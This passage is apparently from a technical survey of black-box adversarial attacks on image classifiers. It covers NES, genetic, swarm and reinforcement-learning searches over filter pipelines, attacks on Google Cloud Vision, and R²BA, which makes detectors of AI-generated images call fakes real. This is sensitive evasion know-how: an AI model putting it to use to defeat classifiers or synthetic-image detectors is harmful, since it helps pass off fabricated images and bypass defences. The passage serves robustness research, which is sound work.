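Natural evolution strategies (NES) apply the estimator to a normal distribution over the settings. The attacker keeps a central group of values $\mu$ and tries $\theta = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where each entry of $\epsilon$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $\epsilon/\sigma$, which gives

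$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\mu+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i .$$

Attackers usually test a step forward and a step backward along each random direction $\epsilon$ and use the difference, $\big[J(\mu+\sigma\epsilon) - J(\mu-\sigma\epsilon)\big]\,\epsilon/(2\sigma)$. Any constant added to the score cancels, so the pairing serves as a baseline. In this form, NES measures slopes by finite differences along random directions rather than one setting at a time.

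*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the averaged score as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original. In the earlier JPEG example, the output jumps from 32 to 48 once the coefficient passes 40. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to a coefficient of 37, about 16% of the draws land above 40, so the average output is 34.5 and its derivative is about 1.3. At 39 the derivative is about 2.0, because the jump is closer. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically no draw from 37 reaches the jump, and the average is as flat as the original.

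The noise therefore has to be wide enough to reach settings that produce different results. If the attacker rounds each draw to a whole JPEG quality, noise much smaller than one unit will usually give the same quality every time.

Very small noise also causes trouble when the method learns $\sigma$ as well as $\mu$. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, show that the plain updates grow in proportion to $1/\sigma$. As the search nears an optimum and $\sigma$ shrinks, the steps overshoot and the search has to start over. They instead use the natural gradient, which limits how much the distribution changes at each step rather than how much its parameters change. For the centre of a normal distribution with independent noise of equal size on every setting, this means multiplying the plain gradient by $\sigma^2$. An attacker who keeps $\sigma$ fixed and uses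 only the sign of each gradient entry can ignore the correction, because rescaling doesn't change the signs.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

An early test of NES on a commercial classifier used pixel changes instead of filters. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which labels uploaded pictures, in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017). The service had several thousand classes and no published list. It returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that didn't appear to be probabilities.

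For an untargeted attack, they took a photograph of a rifle and lowered the highest score among all labels similar in meaning to "gun". For a targeted attack, they wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The service didn't return that label for the original photograph, so there was no score to raise. They therefore started from a photograph of a dog and altered it in small steps to resemble the photograph of the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels and using NES to push its score back up. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper, shows the final image, which looks like the skiers and differs from their photograph by at most 0.1 per colour value. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

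They presented one photograph for each kind of attack, showing that the attacks were possible but not how often they succeeded. In a larger controlled test, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target classes, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and full access to the output probabilities. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures. The 2017 paper reports a mean of 24,780 queries, and the 2018 paper reports a median of 11,550. For comparison, measuring every pixel's slope separately in both directions would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. When the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

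Later attackers needed far fewer queries to fool the same service. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an untargeted attack that succeeded on 91% of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries each. The attack computed its perturbations on 20 other classifiers, for which the attacker had the gradients, and used the queries to adjust the weight of each classifier. Any change in the top label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than getting a photo of skiers labelled as a dog.

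### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Evolutionary methods can do without an estimated gradient altogether. In a genetic algorithm the attacker keeps a population of candidates, and each candidate for a pipeline is a full list of settings. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, use a population of 70 perturbed images. One generation proceeds as follows:

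1. Query the classifier with all 70 candidates and score each one by its margin and its L2 distance from the original.
2. Copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.
3. Draw a few candidates at random and take the best of them as a parent, then do the same for a second parent.
4. Cut both parents at two random points and swap the sections between the cuts.
5. Keep one of the resulting children as it is, and add mutated versions of both.
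6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until 23 pairs of parents have supplied the other 69 candidates.

A mutation in this attack adds a coloured square to the image. In a pipeline, a mutation might change JPEG quality from 60 to 52 or replace a blur with a brightness shift. Swapping sections between two parents is simple for operation strengths but can spoil the order of operations. If one parent has the order blur, noise, JPEG, brightness and the other has JPEG, brightness, blur, noise, replacing the middle two operations of the first with those of the second gives blur, brightness, blur, brightness, which repeats two operations and omits the other two. An attacker who wants each operation exactly once has to repair the child or combine the orders in another way.

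The choice of parents depends only on which candidate scores higher, not by how much. If the target returns only labels, all the candidates that leave the prediction unchanged tie on the classifier's part of the score, so selection among them depends only on distance. The number of queries is the population size times the number of generations. Lapid and colleagues allow 1,200 generations on ImageNet, or 84,000 queries; a limit of 10,000 queries would allow only 142 generations.

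In a particle swarm, each candidate has a position $\theta$ and a velocity $v$. It remembers the best settings it has tried, $b$, and has access to the best that any member of the swarm has tried, $g$. The standard update is

$$v \leftarrow w\,v + c_1 r_1 (b-\theta) + c_2 r_2 (g-\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v,$$

where $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Take a blur with standard deviation 1.0 and velocity 0.2, whose own best value is 1.5 while the swarm's best is 3.0. With $w = 0.7$, $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = 0.4$, the new velocity is $0.14 + 0.375 + 1.2 = 1.715$, so the next blur has a standard deviation of about 2.7.

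This update relies on the values between two good settings being meaningful, which is true of blur strength and roughly true of JPEG quality, but not of the type of operation. If the attacker numbers blur, noise and JPEG as 1, 2 and 3, a particle moving from blur towards JPEG passes through noise only because of the numbering.

### The pipeline as a decision process

All these methods can treat a pipeline as one list of settings. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead choose the operations one at a time, in the Markov decision process described earlier. Each action is the next operation with its settings, and each reward is the resulting change in score.

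The state must contain everything that affects what happens next. This includes the current image, the number of steps left, and the original image, which is needed to calculate the penalty for visible change. If the attacker forbids repeated operations, the state must also list those already used. Applying an operation to the image produces the next state, and the result is random only for operations such as adding noise. The episode ends when the classifier makes a mistake, the agent chooses to stop, or the steps or queries run out.

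Suppose the untouched image scores 0.11. Blur raises the score to 0.30, added noise lowers it to 0.25, and JPEG compression raises it to 0.80. The rewards are the changes in score: 0.19, −0.05 and 0.55. An agent that always took the best immediate reward might never add the noise, even if the JPEG step works only because of the noise.

The stopping rule also affects what the agent learns. If the episode ends at the target model's first mistake, the agent loses any reward that further operations would have earned, so it may learn to delay the mistake and collect a higher score first. A bonus for each mistake, or a penalty for each step, removes that incentive.

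The attacker runs the image operations on their own computer and needs the classifier only for the loss. They can therefore measure how far a processed image is from the original and discard it without a query if it exceeds the limit. If the attacker rewards every step, each four-step episode takes four queries, after a single query for the original image, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers about 2,500 pipelines. Scoring only the finished image takes one query per pipeline, so the same budget covers 10,000.

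### Learning the value of an action

Value learning estimates how much reward the agent can still expect after each action. The estimate, $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the best value available from the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

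Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the example, suppose the current value of adding noise to the blurred image is 0.30 and the value of the JPEG step that follows is 0.55. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $-0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.55 \approx 0.47$, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.32. The agent learns that adding noise is worthwhile even though its immediate reward is negative.

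A table of values would need a row for every possible image, so a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network trained to reduce the squared gap between its output and the target. It usually learns from a random selection of stored past steps and computes the targets with an older copy of itself, so that the targets don't shift at every update. The maximum over actions is easy to find for a short list of filters, but if a filter's strength is continuous, the attacker usually has to restrict the agent to a few levels, such as weak, medium and strong blur.

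Actor-critic methods combine a policy (the actor) with an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward from each state (the critic). After each step they compute

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is positive if the step turned out better than the critic expected. The actor then moves by $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)$, with step size $\eta$, and the critic moves $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. If the critic gives the blurred image a value of 0.40 and the noisy one 0.55, then $\delta \approx 0.07$ and the actor becomes more likely to add noise.

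The critic acts as a baseline that varies by state. It reduces variance but, as Salimans and colleagues point out, it can bias the gradient. A constant baseline adds no bias, but an actor-critic method uses $V(s')$ in place of future rewards, so the critic's errors enter the actor's updates. Unlike deep Q-networks, actor-critic methods handle continuous strengths directly, because the actor can draw them from a normal distribution.

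### One step or several

Picking all the settings at once, in a single-step episode, is a bandit problem: the attacker makes one choice and observes its reward. Because there is no later state, the discount has no effect, the Q-learning target is just the reward, and the critic is just a baseline. If the policy is a normal distribution with fixed spread over the settings for one image, REINFORCE and NES have the same update, so the search is the same whether a paper calls it reinforcement learning or evolution.

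For a single image and operations without randomness, choosing the settings step by step cannot lead to a better final pipeline than choosing them all at once. Each intermediate image follows entirely from the settings, so the attacker could write the best sequence down in advance. A sequential formulation can still help in other ways:

- Rewards after each step show which operation raised the score, whereas a final score gives all of them equal credit.
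- If an operation is random, the agent can look at its result before choosing the next one.
- The agent can stop early and use fewer operations on easy images.
- Later choices can depend on earlier ones, such as a high JPEG quality after strong blur and a low quality after weak blur.

A one-step policy can share the last advantage of sequential agents by sampling the blur first and then sampling the quality from a distribution that depends on the blur. If it sampled them independently, it would waste half its samples on mismatched pairs until it settled on one combination.

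Salimans and colleagues find that, when single actions have little effect on the total reward, the variance of a policy gradient grows almost linearly with the number of steps. NES avoids this growth by adding its noise once, to the parameters. They recommend NES for long episodes whose actions have lasting effects, but a pipeline of four operations is short. Splitting the same choices over four steps doesn't itself add noise, because the log-probability of the whole pipeline is a sum over the choices either way. The larger drawback of splitting is the extra queries needed for intermediate rewards.

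A more elaborate agent can be justified when one policy is shared across images. The policy takes the image as input and may learn, for instance, that dark images need a different brightness shift from bright ones. It can then propose settings for a new image without searching from scratch. If training takes 500,000 queries and each new image takes another 100, while a fresh search takes 5,000 per image, the shared policy uses fewer queries in total once the attacker has more than 102 images. With only one image, the policy has nothing to generalise from, and its training queries should be counted as part of the attack.

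### Why ten settings are easier than 150,528 pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values an attacker can change, while a filter pipeline may have about ten settings. The attacker gets one number per query and has to work out how each value or setting contributed to it, which is easier when there are fewer of them.

Repeating the two-filter choice $D$ times shows how the noise builds up. Let each choice have its own logit, and let the score be the sum of the $D$ results. The gradient for the first choice is still 0.15, but the random results of all the others now affect its estimate. Even after subtracting the average total as a baseline, the estimate has a standard deviation of

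$$0.15\sqrt{D-1}.$$

With ten choices, the noise in a gradient estimate from a single draw is 0.45, three times the size of the gradient, so averaging nine draws reduces the noise to the size of the gradient. With 150,528 choices, the noise is about 58, and reducing it to the same level takes 150,527 draws.

NES has the same difficulty. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one random direction, which in a large space is usually almost perpendicular to the true gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that with $n$ settings, the mean squared length of the resulting estimate is about $n$ times that of the true gradient. This implies that an estimate from 25 pairs of queries typically has an alignment with the true gradient of about 0.83 for ten settings and about 0.013 for 150,528, where 1 is perfect agreement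 and 0 is none.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) prove in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that searching with pairs of function values slows convergence by a factor of at most $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, compared with using gradients. The error in such problems is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error takes up to $d$ times as many steps. They also prove that no method limited to such pairs can do better in general, apart from constant and sometimes logarithmic factors.

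These results assume a convex function, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. A classifier's loss is not convex. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) describes a guarantee for Gaussian-smoothing search on some functions that are neither smooth nor convex. But the guarantee requires a limit on how fast the function changes, and a jump caused by rounding violates that limit. The theory is more useful for explaining why extra dimensions require more queries than for predicting how many queries an attack on a pipeline will take.

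Pixel attacks in practice need far fewer queries than the worst case, partly because a rough gradient is enough. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, so that about 60% were right. A single step in that direction, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, made an ImageNet classifier misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 images. The step works because it makes many small changes, each slightly more likely to raise the loss than lower it, and together they change the loss by a large amount.

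Ilyas and colleagues also prove that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But the attacker does know a good deal, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. An attack that used both facts failed on 4.6% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, this attack needed an average of 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

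A filter pipeline reduces the search much further, because each setting changes all the pixels together in a fixed pattern. Having only ten settings also makes more powerful search methods practical. Covariance matrix adaptation, an evolution strategy that learns which settings should change together, has been extremely successful in low to medium dimensions, according to Salimans and colleagues. It stores one number for each setting and one for each pair of settings, which comes to 55 numbers for ten settings and about 11.3 billion for 150,528 pixel values.

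The difficulty of the search depends on the number of independent directions that affect the score, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a regression model in which every input appears twice, which doubles the number of parameters but makes the model no harder to fit. A neural-network policy with a million weights that controls ten filter settings may therefore be much easier to train than its size suggests.

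However, ten settings can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, so for some pictures none of the permitted pipelines may fool the classifier. In those cases, a good search will reveal this quickly, but it cannot raise the success rate.

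## Experiments that tune whole-image filters by evolutionary or swarm search

*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) builds a pipeline from imitations of five Instagram filters. Each filter has two settings, so the pipeline has ten parameters, few enough to search without gradients. Clarendon brightens light areas and darkens dark ones, Juno strengthens reds and yellows, and Reyes fades the picture. Gingham lowers highlights and saturation, and Lark raises exposure while dulling reds.

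### Two nested loops

Each filter $f$ has an intensity $\alpha$, which sets how far it changes the colours, and a weight $s$, which blends the result with the original:

$$x' = (1-s)\,x + s\,f_\alpha(x).$$

If a filter turns a colour value of 0.40 into 0.60, applying it with a weight of 0.5 gives 0.50. A weight of zero switches the filter off.

An outer genetic algorithm searches for the sequence, and an inner loop tunes $\alpha$ and $s$ for every filter in it. The attack starts with ten random sequences, all with $\alpha = s = 1$. One generation then runs as follows:

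1. Take a batch of 100 images.
2. Draw two parent sequences at random, cut both at the same point, and join the front of one to the back of the other. The filters keep the settings that earlier generations tuned for them.
3. With a probability of 0.5, replace a filter in the child with another one at random settings.
4. Hold the child's sequence fixed and tune its settings for three rounds, with five trial versions in each round.
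5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten children.
6. Apply each child to the whole batch. Record the share of predictions that it changes and the share of images that a defence flags as suspicious.
7. Rank the ten parents and ten children together, and keep the best ten for the next batch.

For step 4, Baia and colleagues compared another genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy that follows an estimated gradient, and a simple method that draws one new set of random settings and keeps it if it performs better than the old set.

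They also allowed each filter only once per sequence. With five filters and five places in the sequence, every candidate contains the same filters, and only their order and settings can differ. In this case, steps 2 and 3 can produce repeated filters, and the published pseudo-code has no step to repair them.

### One sequence for many images

The attack is universal, meaning the attacker searches once and applies the same sequence to every image. Baia and colleagues searched on 200 CIFAR-10 images in two batches, making three passes through them. They applied the winning sequence, with its settings unchanged, to 9,800 other test images. The target was a small convolutional network. Like Warnecke and Rieck, they counted every changed prediction as a success.

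Working with batches also gives the search a graded score. A single image scores 1 if its label changes and 0 if it doesn't, but the share of changed labels among 100 images moves in steps of 0.01. The attacker can therefore rank sequences without seeing any probabilities.

The search needs many queries up front. If every trial covers the whole batch, ten children with 16 trials each take 16,000 queries per generation, or 96,000 over six generations, not counting the starting population or any extra queries made by the defence. Spread over 9,800 images, this is about ten queries per image, and further images need no additional queries.

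Later in 2021, *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, by Baia, Milani and Poggioni, extended the attack to sequences of up to eight filters and added an objective for image quality. The table gives both papers' results in per cent. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the defence flagged.

| Version | Filters | Success, 200 search images | Success, 9,800 new images | Detected, new images |
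|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random contest | 5 | 61.0 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Inner genetic algorithm | 5 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 3.4 |
| Inner evolution strategy | 5 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 3.5 |
| With image quality | 5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| With image quality | 6 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 1.9 |
| With image quality | 7 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 2.3 |
| With image quality | 8 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 1.2 |

The sequences carry over well to new images, losing two to seven percentage points. Careful tuning helps only modestly. On new images, the evolution strategy beat the random contest by about seven points, even though it tried 15 sets of settings per child and the contest tried one new set. The later version succeeded more often, but this doesn't show that a quality objective helps the attack, because that version also searched for six passes instead of three.

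Researchers still use evolutionary search for universal attacks on pixels. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) evolve one noise pattern that works on many images, using a single objective that includes penalties. They search only over continuous values, because a noise pattern has no operations to choose or order.

### Trading success against detection

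The defence in these experiments is Feature Squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions for an image with its predictions for simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and the others smoothed. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the defence flags the image. It works well against faint pixel patterns because smoothing destroys them, which changes the prediction back.

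The attacker wants to minimise two numbers at once, $1-\text{success}$ and the detection rate. Instead of weighting them, Baia and colleagues use NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Take three sequences:

| Sequence | 1 − success | Detection rate | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
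| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. NSGA-II keeps undominated candidates first. If there are too many, it keeps those in sparsely populated parts of the range, so the population covers different compromises. Finally, the attack outputs the undominated candidate closest to zero on both objectives, which here is B. An attacker who cared more about detection could pick A from the same population without searching again.

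Detection rates are below 5%, compared with the 84.5% that Feature Squeezing achieved on CIFAR-10 across 11 earlier attacks, but the two-objective search may explain little of the difference. A colour filter changes the image smoothly, so smoothing the result leaves the filter's effect in place and the prediction stays wrong. The detection threshold is also lenient, at 1.7547 on a scale where two completely different predictions score 2. Baia and colleagues did not run the search without the detection objective, so they did not measure how much that objective contributes.

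They argue that a fair comparison with other attacks should leave out the images that a defence would block. Baia's doctoral thesis, *One-for-Many*, lists the success and detection rates of four well-known white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, which makes such a comparison possible. All figures are in per cent.

| Attack | Success | Detected | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 85 | 20.8 | 67 |
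| Basic iterative method | 92 | 55.0 | 41 |
| DeepFool | 98 | 77.4 | 22 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Five filters, evolution strategy | 63.7 | 3.5 | 61 |
| Eight filters, with image quality | 79.2 | 1.2 | 78 |

The five-filter attack performs slightly worse than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The eight-filter attack beats all four white-box attacks. The comparison is rough because the white-box attacks use gradients and compute a new perturbation for each image, while the filter attack had the advantage of being tuned against the same defence it was tested on.

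For the quality objective, Baia, Milani and Poggioni first tried NIQE, BRISQUE and NIMA, three standard scores that rate an image without comparing it to the original, but none was clearly related to how strongly the filters had changed the image. They instead trained a neural network to reproduce clean images and used its reconstruction error, assuming that heavily altered images would be harder to reproduce. The reconstruction error also missed some bad results, and they report that longer filter sequences sometimes give dull, "sandblasted" pictures.

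### A separate sequence for each image

In her thesis Baia also ran the attack separately on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, with ten filters to choose from. The targets were MobileNet-v1, VGG19 and ResNet50, three older networks trained on ImageNet. With ten sequences, ten generations and the same inner loop, the attack uses at most

$$10 + 10\,(10\times 3\times 5 + 10) = 1{,}610$$

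queries per image. Baia compared it with ColorFool, a black-box attack that recolours regions of the picture found by a segmentation network. The last column shows how often a successful image also changed the prediction of another of the three networks, averaged over the six pairs. All figures are in per cent.

| Attack | MobileNet-v1 | VGG19 | ResNet50 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three filters | 64.6 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
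| Four filters | 75.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Six filters | 90.0 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 61.8 |
| ColorFool | 92.3 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 29.1 |

The score in this experiment is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Until a candidate succeeds, all candidates tie and the inner loop estimates a gradient of zero, and once one succeeds, the attack has reached its goal. The search therefore amounts to trying up to 1,610 more or less random filter sequences. Its high success rate shows that sequences that change the label are common, but not that evolution is good at finding them.

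The transfer results are the closest these experiments come to finding one sequence that works on several networks. An attacker could search for such a sequence directly by averaging success over networks as well as images, but Baia optimised her universal sequences against one classifier and left optimising against several to future work.

Images altered with six filters transfer to other networks much better than those altered with three, probably because the image changes more. Six filters also push the original label further down the ranking, to an average rank between 22 and 36 depending on the network, while ColorFool usually moved it only to second place. An image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary is less likely to cross another's.

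Baia also passed the successful images through a network trained to remove Instagram filters. With six filters, 71% to 74% of the images still fooled the classifier, compared with 37% to 46% for ColorFool. NIMA and NIQE scores were almost the same before and after the attack. Baia takes this as a sign of good quality, but the evidence is weak because she and her co-authors had earlier found both scores unsuitable for filtered CIFAR-10 images.

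A smaller experiment tests whether the inner loop is worth the extra queries. Baia attacked a network that recognises emotions in faces, using 80 photographs and two objectives, success and SSIM. With three filters, the evolution strategy succeeded on 91.25% of the images. Removing the inner loop and leaving new filters at random settings gave 86.25%, a difference of four images. By the query formula, the version without an inner loop needs only 110 queries. With five filters, the success rate was 96.25% with the inner loop and 91.25% without it, while leaving every setting at its default gave 95%. The inner loop may help, but an attacker with a limited number of queries could use the other 1,500 to try more sequences. When Baia counted only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, success fell to between 70% and 75%.

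### A particle swarm against detectors of AI-generated images

R²BA, an attack by Xie and colleagues, uses ordinary processing to try to make a detector classify an AI-generated picture as real. It applies Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and a light spot, always in that order. The light spot imitates a torch shining on the picture and has four settings: two for position, one for brightness and one for radius. Blur has two settings, and compression and noise have one each, so each particle has eight numbers to tune.

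The fitness function is the detector's output:

$$F(\theta) = D\big(T_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the probability that the picture is fake. The swarm minimises $F$, and the attack succeeds when a particle gets below 0.5. It tests 100 random particles first and stops if any succeeds. Otherwise it moves the swarm and tries again, for at most ten rounds or 1,000 queries. If several particles succeed, it outputs the one with the highest SSIM.

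The fitness function $F$ does not measure visible change, so an operation with no effect on the detector's output can take any strength without changing $F$. Xie and colleagues describe the search as strengthening the operations that hurt a detector and weakening the others to preserve the image, but $F$ does not reward that weakening. Only the permitted ranges and the final choice by SSIM limit visible change to the image.

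Xie and colleagues compared R²BA with four white-box and three black-box attacks on images generated by ProGAN, VQDM and a latent diffusion model. The table omits two white-box attacks whose success rates were close to those of PGD. StatAttack is a white-box attack that also processes images, aiming to match the statistics of real photographs. Success is the average over detectors, in per cent. SSIM and BRISQUE are averages over the three sets of images, and a lower BRISQUE score means better quality.

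| Attack | Access | Success, ProGAN | Success, VQDM | Success, latent diffusion | SSIM | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | white-box | 32.1 | 25.4 | 10.4 | 0.68 | 44.2 |
| StatAttack | white-box | 26.0 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 0.57 | 45.1 |
| SimBA | black-box | 36.9 | 38.2 | 25.7 | 0.48 | 57.3 |
| BruSLe | black-box | 67.4 | 75.0 | 52.7 | 0.60 | 69.0 |
| Square | black-box | 80.7 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 0.57 | 92.7 |
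| R²BA | black-box | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.3 | 0.74 | 29.8 |

R²BA has the highest success rate and the best image scores, though its SSIM of 0.74 is still far from 1. Its lead over the gradient attacks is doubtful. On the latent-diffusion images, PGD never succeeded against one detector, while the Square attack succeeded 87.5% of the time with the same limit of 20/255 per colour value. The gradient attack was probably broken, judging by the signs that Athalye and colleagues list, so the comparison with Square is more informative.

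The swarm's own contribution is also unclear. With random strengths and no search, success on the VQDM images averaged 18.1%, but that test tried only one random draw per image, whereas R²BA gets up to 1,000 attempts. Against a detector called FatFormer, R²BA succeeded on every VQDM image with an average of 129 queries. Because it checks for success only after each round of 100 queries, the attacks on at least 71% of those images must have succeeded in the first round, before the swarm moved. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that first-round success is common. They also found that, with the total held at 1,000 queries, success rose with the number of particles, so extra starting points helped more than extra rounds of movement.

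The published settings may explain why movement adds little. Swarms usually multiply a particle's previous velocity by a factor below 1 at each step, but R²BA uses a factor that falls from nearly 5 to 1, so particles will tend to overshoot and end up at the limits of the permitted ranges. Half the time, the update also adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a particle's position. For JPEG quality this is at most one step out of 90, but the noise variance has a total range of only about 0.0003, so almost any addition would push the variance to its maximum unless the program rescales the settings first.

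The search probably matters more against detectors that are harder to fool. A version of UnivFD retrained with a method called DRCT was fooled by 0.5% of single random draws, while R²BA fooled it on 89.8% of images. A test with 1,000 random draws per image would show how much of this gain comes from the swarm search.

Processing the finished images again weakens the attack. On the VQDM images, average success fell from 96.6% to 71.7% after further JPEG compression, 61.9% after resizing, 54.0% after added noise and 50.0% after rotation. The Square attack did worse in each case, falling to between 30% and 52%. Xie and colleagues point out that further similar processing moves the image away from the strengths the search chose. An image that evades a detector on the attacker's computer may therefore fail after a website compresses it.

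The success rates above are a poor guide to how R²BA would perform against detectors trained on the output of newer generators, because those detectors may rely on different traces. DRCT dates from 2024 and UnivFD from 2023, and the images came from generators published by 2022. Three of the tested detectors had only 77% to 89% accuracy on the VQDM data even before the attack.

### Which operations to combine, and in what order

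Before building the attack, Xie and colleagues applied each operation at one fixed strength and found that the detectors had different weaknesses. On the ProGAN images, noise fooled the CNNSpot detector 12% of the time and JPEG compression never did, whereas noise fooled FatFormer 1% of the time and compression fooled it 23% of the time.

Combining operations raised the attack's success rate in some cases and lowered it in others. On the latent-diffusion images, blur alone fooled FatFormer 18% of the time, while blur followed by compression fooled it 87% of the time. Against the retrained UnivFD, adding compression reduced success from 12% to 2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that heavy processing distorts an image so much that the detector classifies it as fake because of the distortion.

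The results change when the swarm tunes the strengths. The table gives success rates in per cent on the VQDM images. ConvB is another detector trained with DRCT.

| Operations | FatFormer | UnivFD (DRCT) | ConvB (DRCT) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 78.1 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 358 |
| JPEG only | 100.0 | 67.6 | 78.7 | 303 |
| Noise only | 53.8 | 24.9 | 60.2 | 649 |
| Light spot only | 14.4 | 14.1 | 31.5 | 866 |
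| All except blur | 100.0 | 69.4 | 93.4 | 291 |
| All except JPEG | 94.4 | 87.6 | 96.2 | 237 |
| All except noise | 100.0 | 88.2 | 99.1 | 185 |
| All except light spot | 100.0 | 80.6 | 97.2 | 242 |
| All four | 100.0 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 168 |

With tuned strengths, the full set of operations was at least as successful as any smaller set against every detector. This makes sense because the search can weaken an unhelpful operation until it has little or no effect. For instance, a one-pixel blur window leaves the image unchanged, and JPEG compression at quality 100 changes it very little.

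Adding more operations can be unnecessary. JPEG compression alone fooled FatFormer on every image, in about as many queries as the full pipeline, and kept the images closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.88 against 0.83. Against the retrained UnivFD, however, leaving out blur reduced success by 20 points. An attacker who doesn't know the detector is somewhat more likely to succeed with all four operations, but they change the images more visibly.

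The Instagram experiments also suggest that longer pipelines are harder to tune, although they can produce a wider range of changes. With the inner genetic algorithm, success on the 200 search images was 58.5% for three filters, 52.0% for four and 68.5% for five. The evolution strategy also did slightly worse with four filters than with three. If a filter's weight can go down to zero, a four-filter sequence can do anything a three-filter sequence can, so the lower success with four would be a failure of the search. In the later version with up to eight filters, success on new images stopped improving after about six or seven.

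There is less experimental evidence about order. Xie and colleagues used one order throughout. Baia and colleagues let the order vary but never compared the result with a fixed order, and Baia leaves the effect of order to future work. Hsiung and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having found a gain from learning the order, though for different operations. There is good reason to expect order to matter in R²BA too, because it adds noise after compression, and compressing last would remove some of that noise before it reached the detector.

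A search over subsets and orders should therefore compare pipelines after tuning their strengths. At fixed strengths, it might reject a combination that would work at a milder setting. Adding one operation at a time and keeping only immediate improvements carries a similar risk. Tuning every list is practical for a short pipeline. Four operations can form 64 ordered lists without repetition, so 15 trials per list, as in Baia's inner loop, take 960 queries. Trying the four single operations first would be sensible, since one may be enough against a detector like FatFormer.

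## Experiments in which a trained agent chooses filters and where to apply them

Instead of filtering the whole image, an attacker can distort only the regions that affect the classifier most. In *PatchAttack* (2020), an agent covers parts of an image with $C$ plain rectangles. It takes $4C$ actions in sequence, which set the positions and sizes of the rectangles. For an untargeted attack the reward is

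$$r = \ln(1-y) - A/\sigma^2,$$

where $y$ is the probability of the correct class, $A$ is the area that the rectangles cover, and the constant $\sigma$ sets the price of that area. Lowering $y$ from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the first term from −2.30 to −0.92, so it is worthwhile if the extra area costs less than 1.39.

The rectangles are easy to see. *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues) shows a picture that PatchAttack changed by an L2 distance of 191. For comparison, the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 388.

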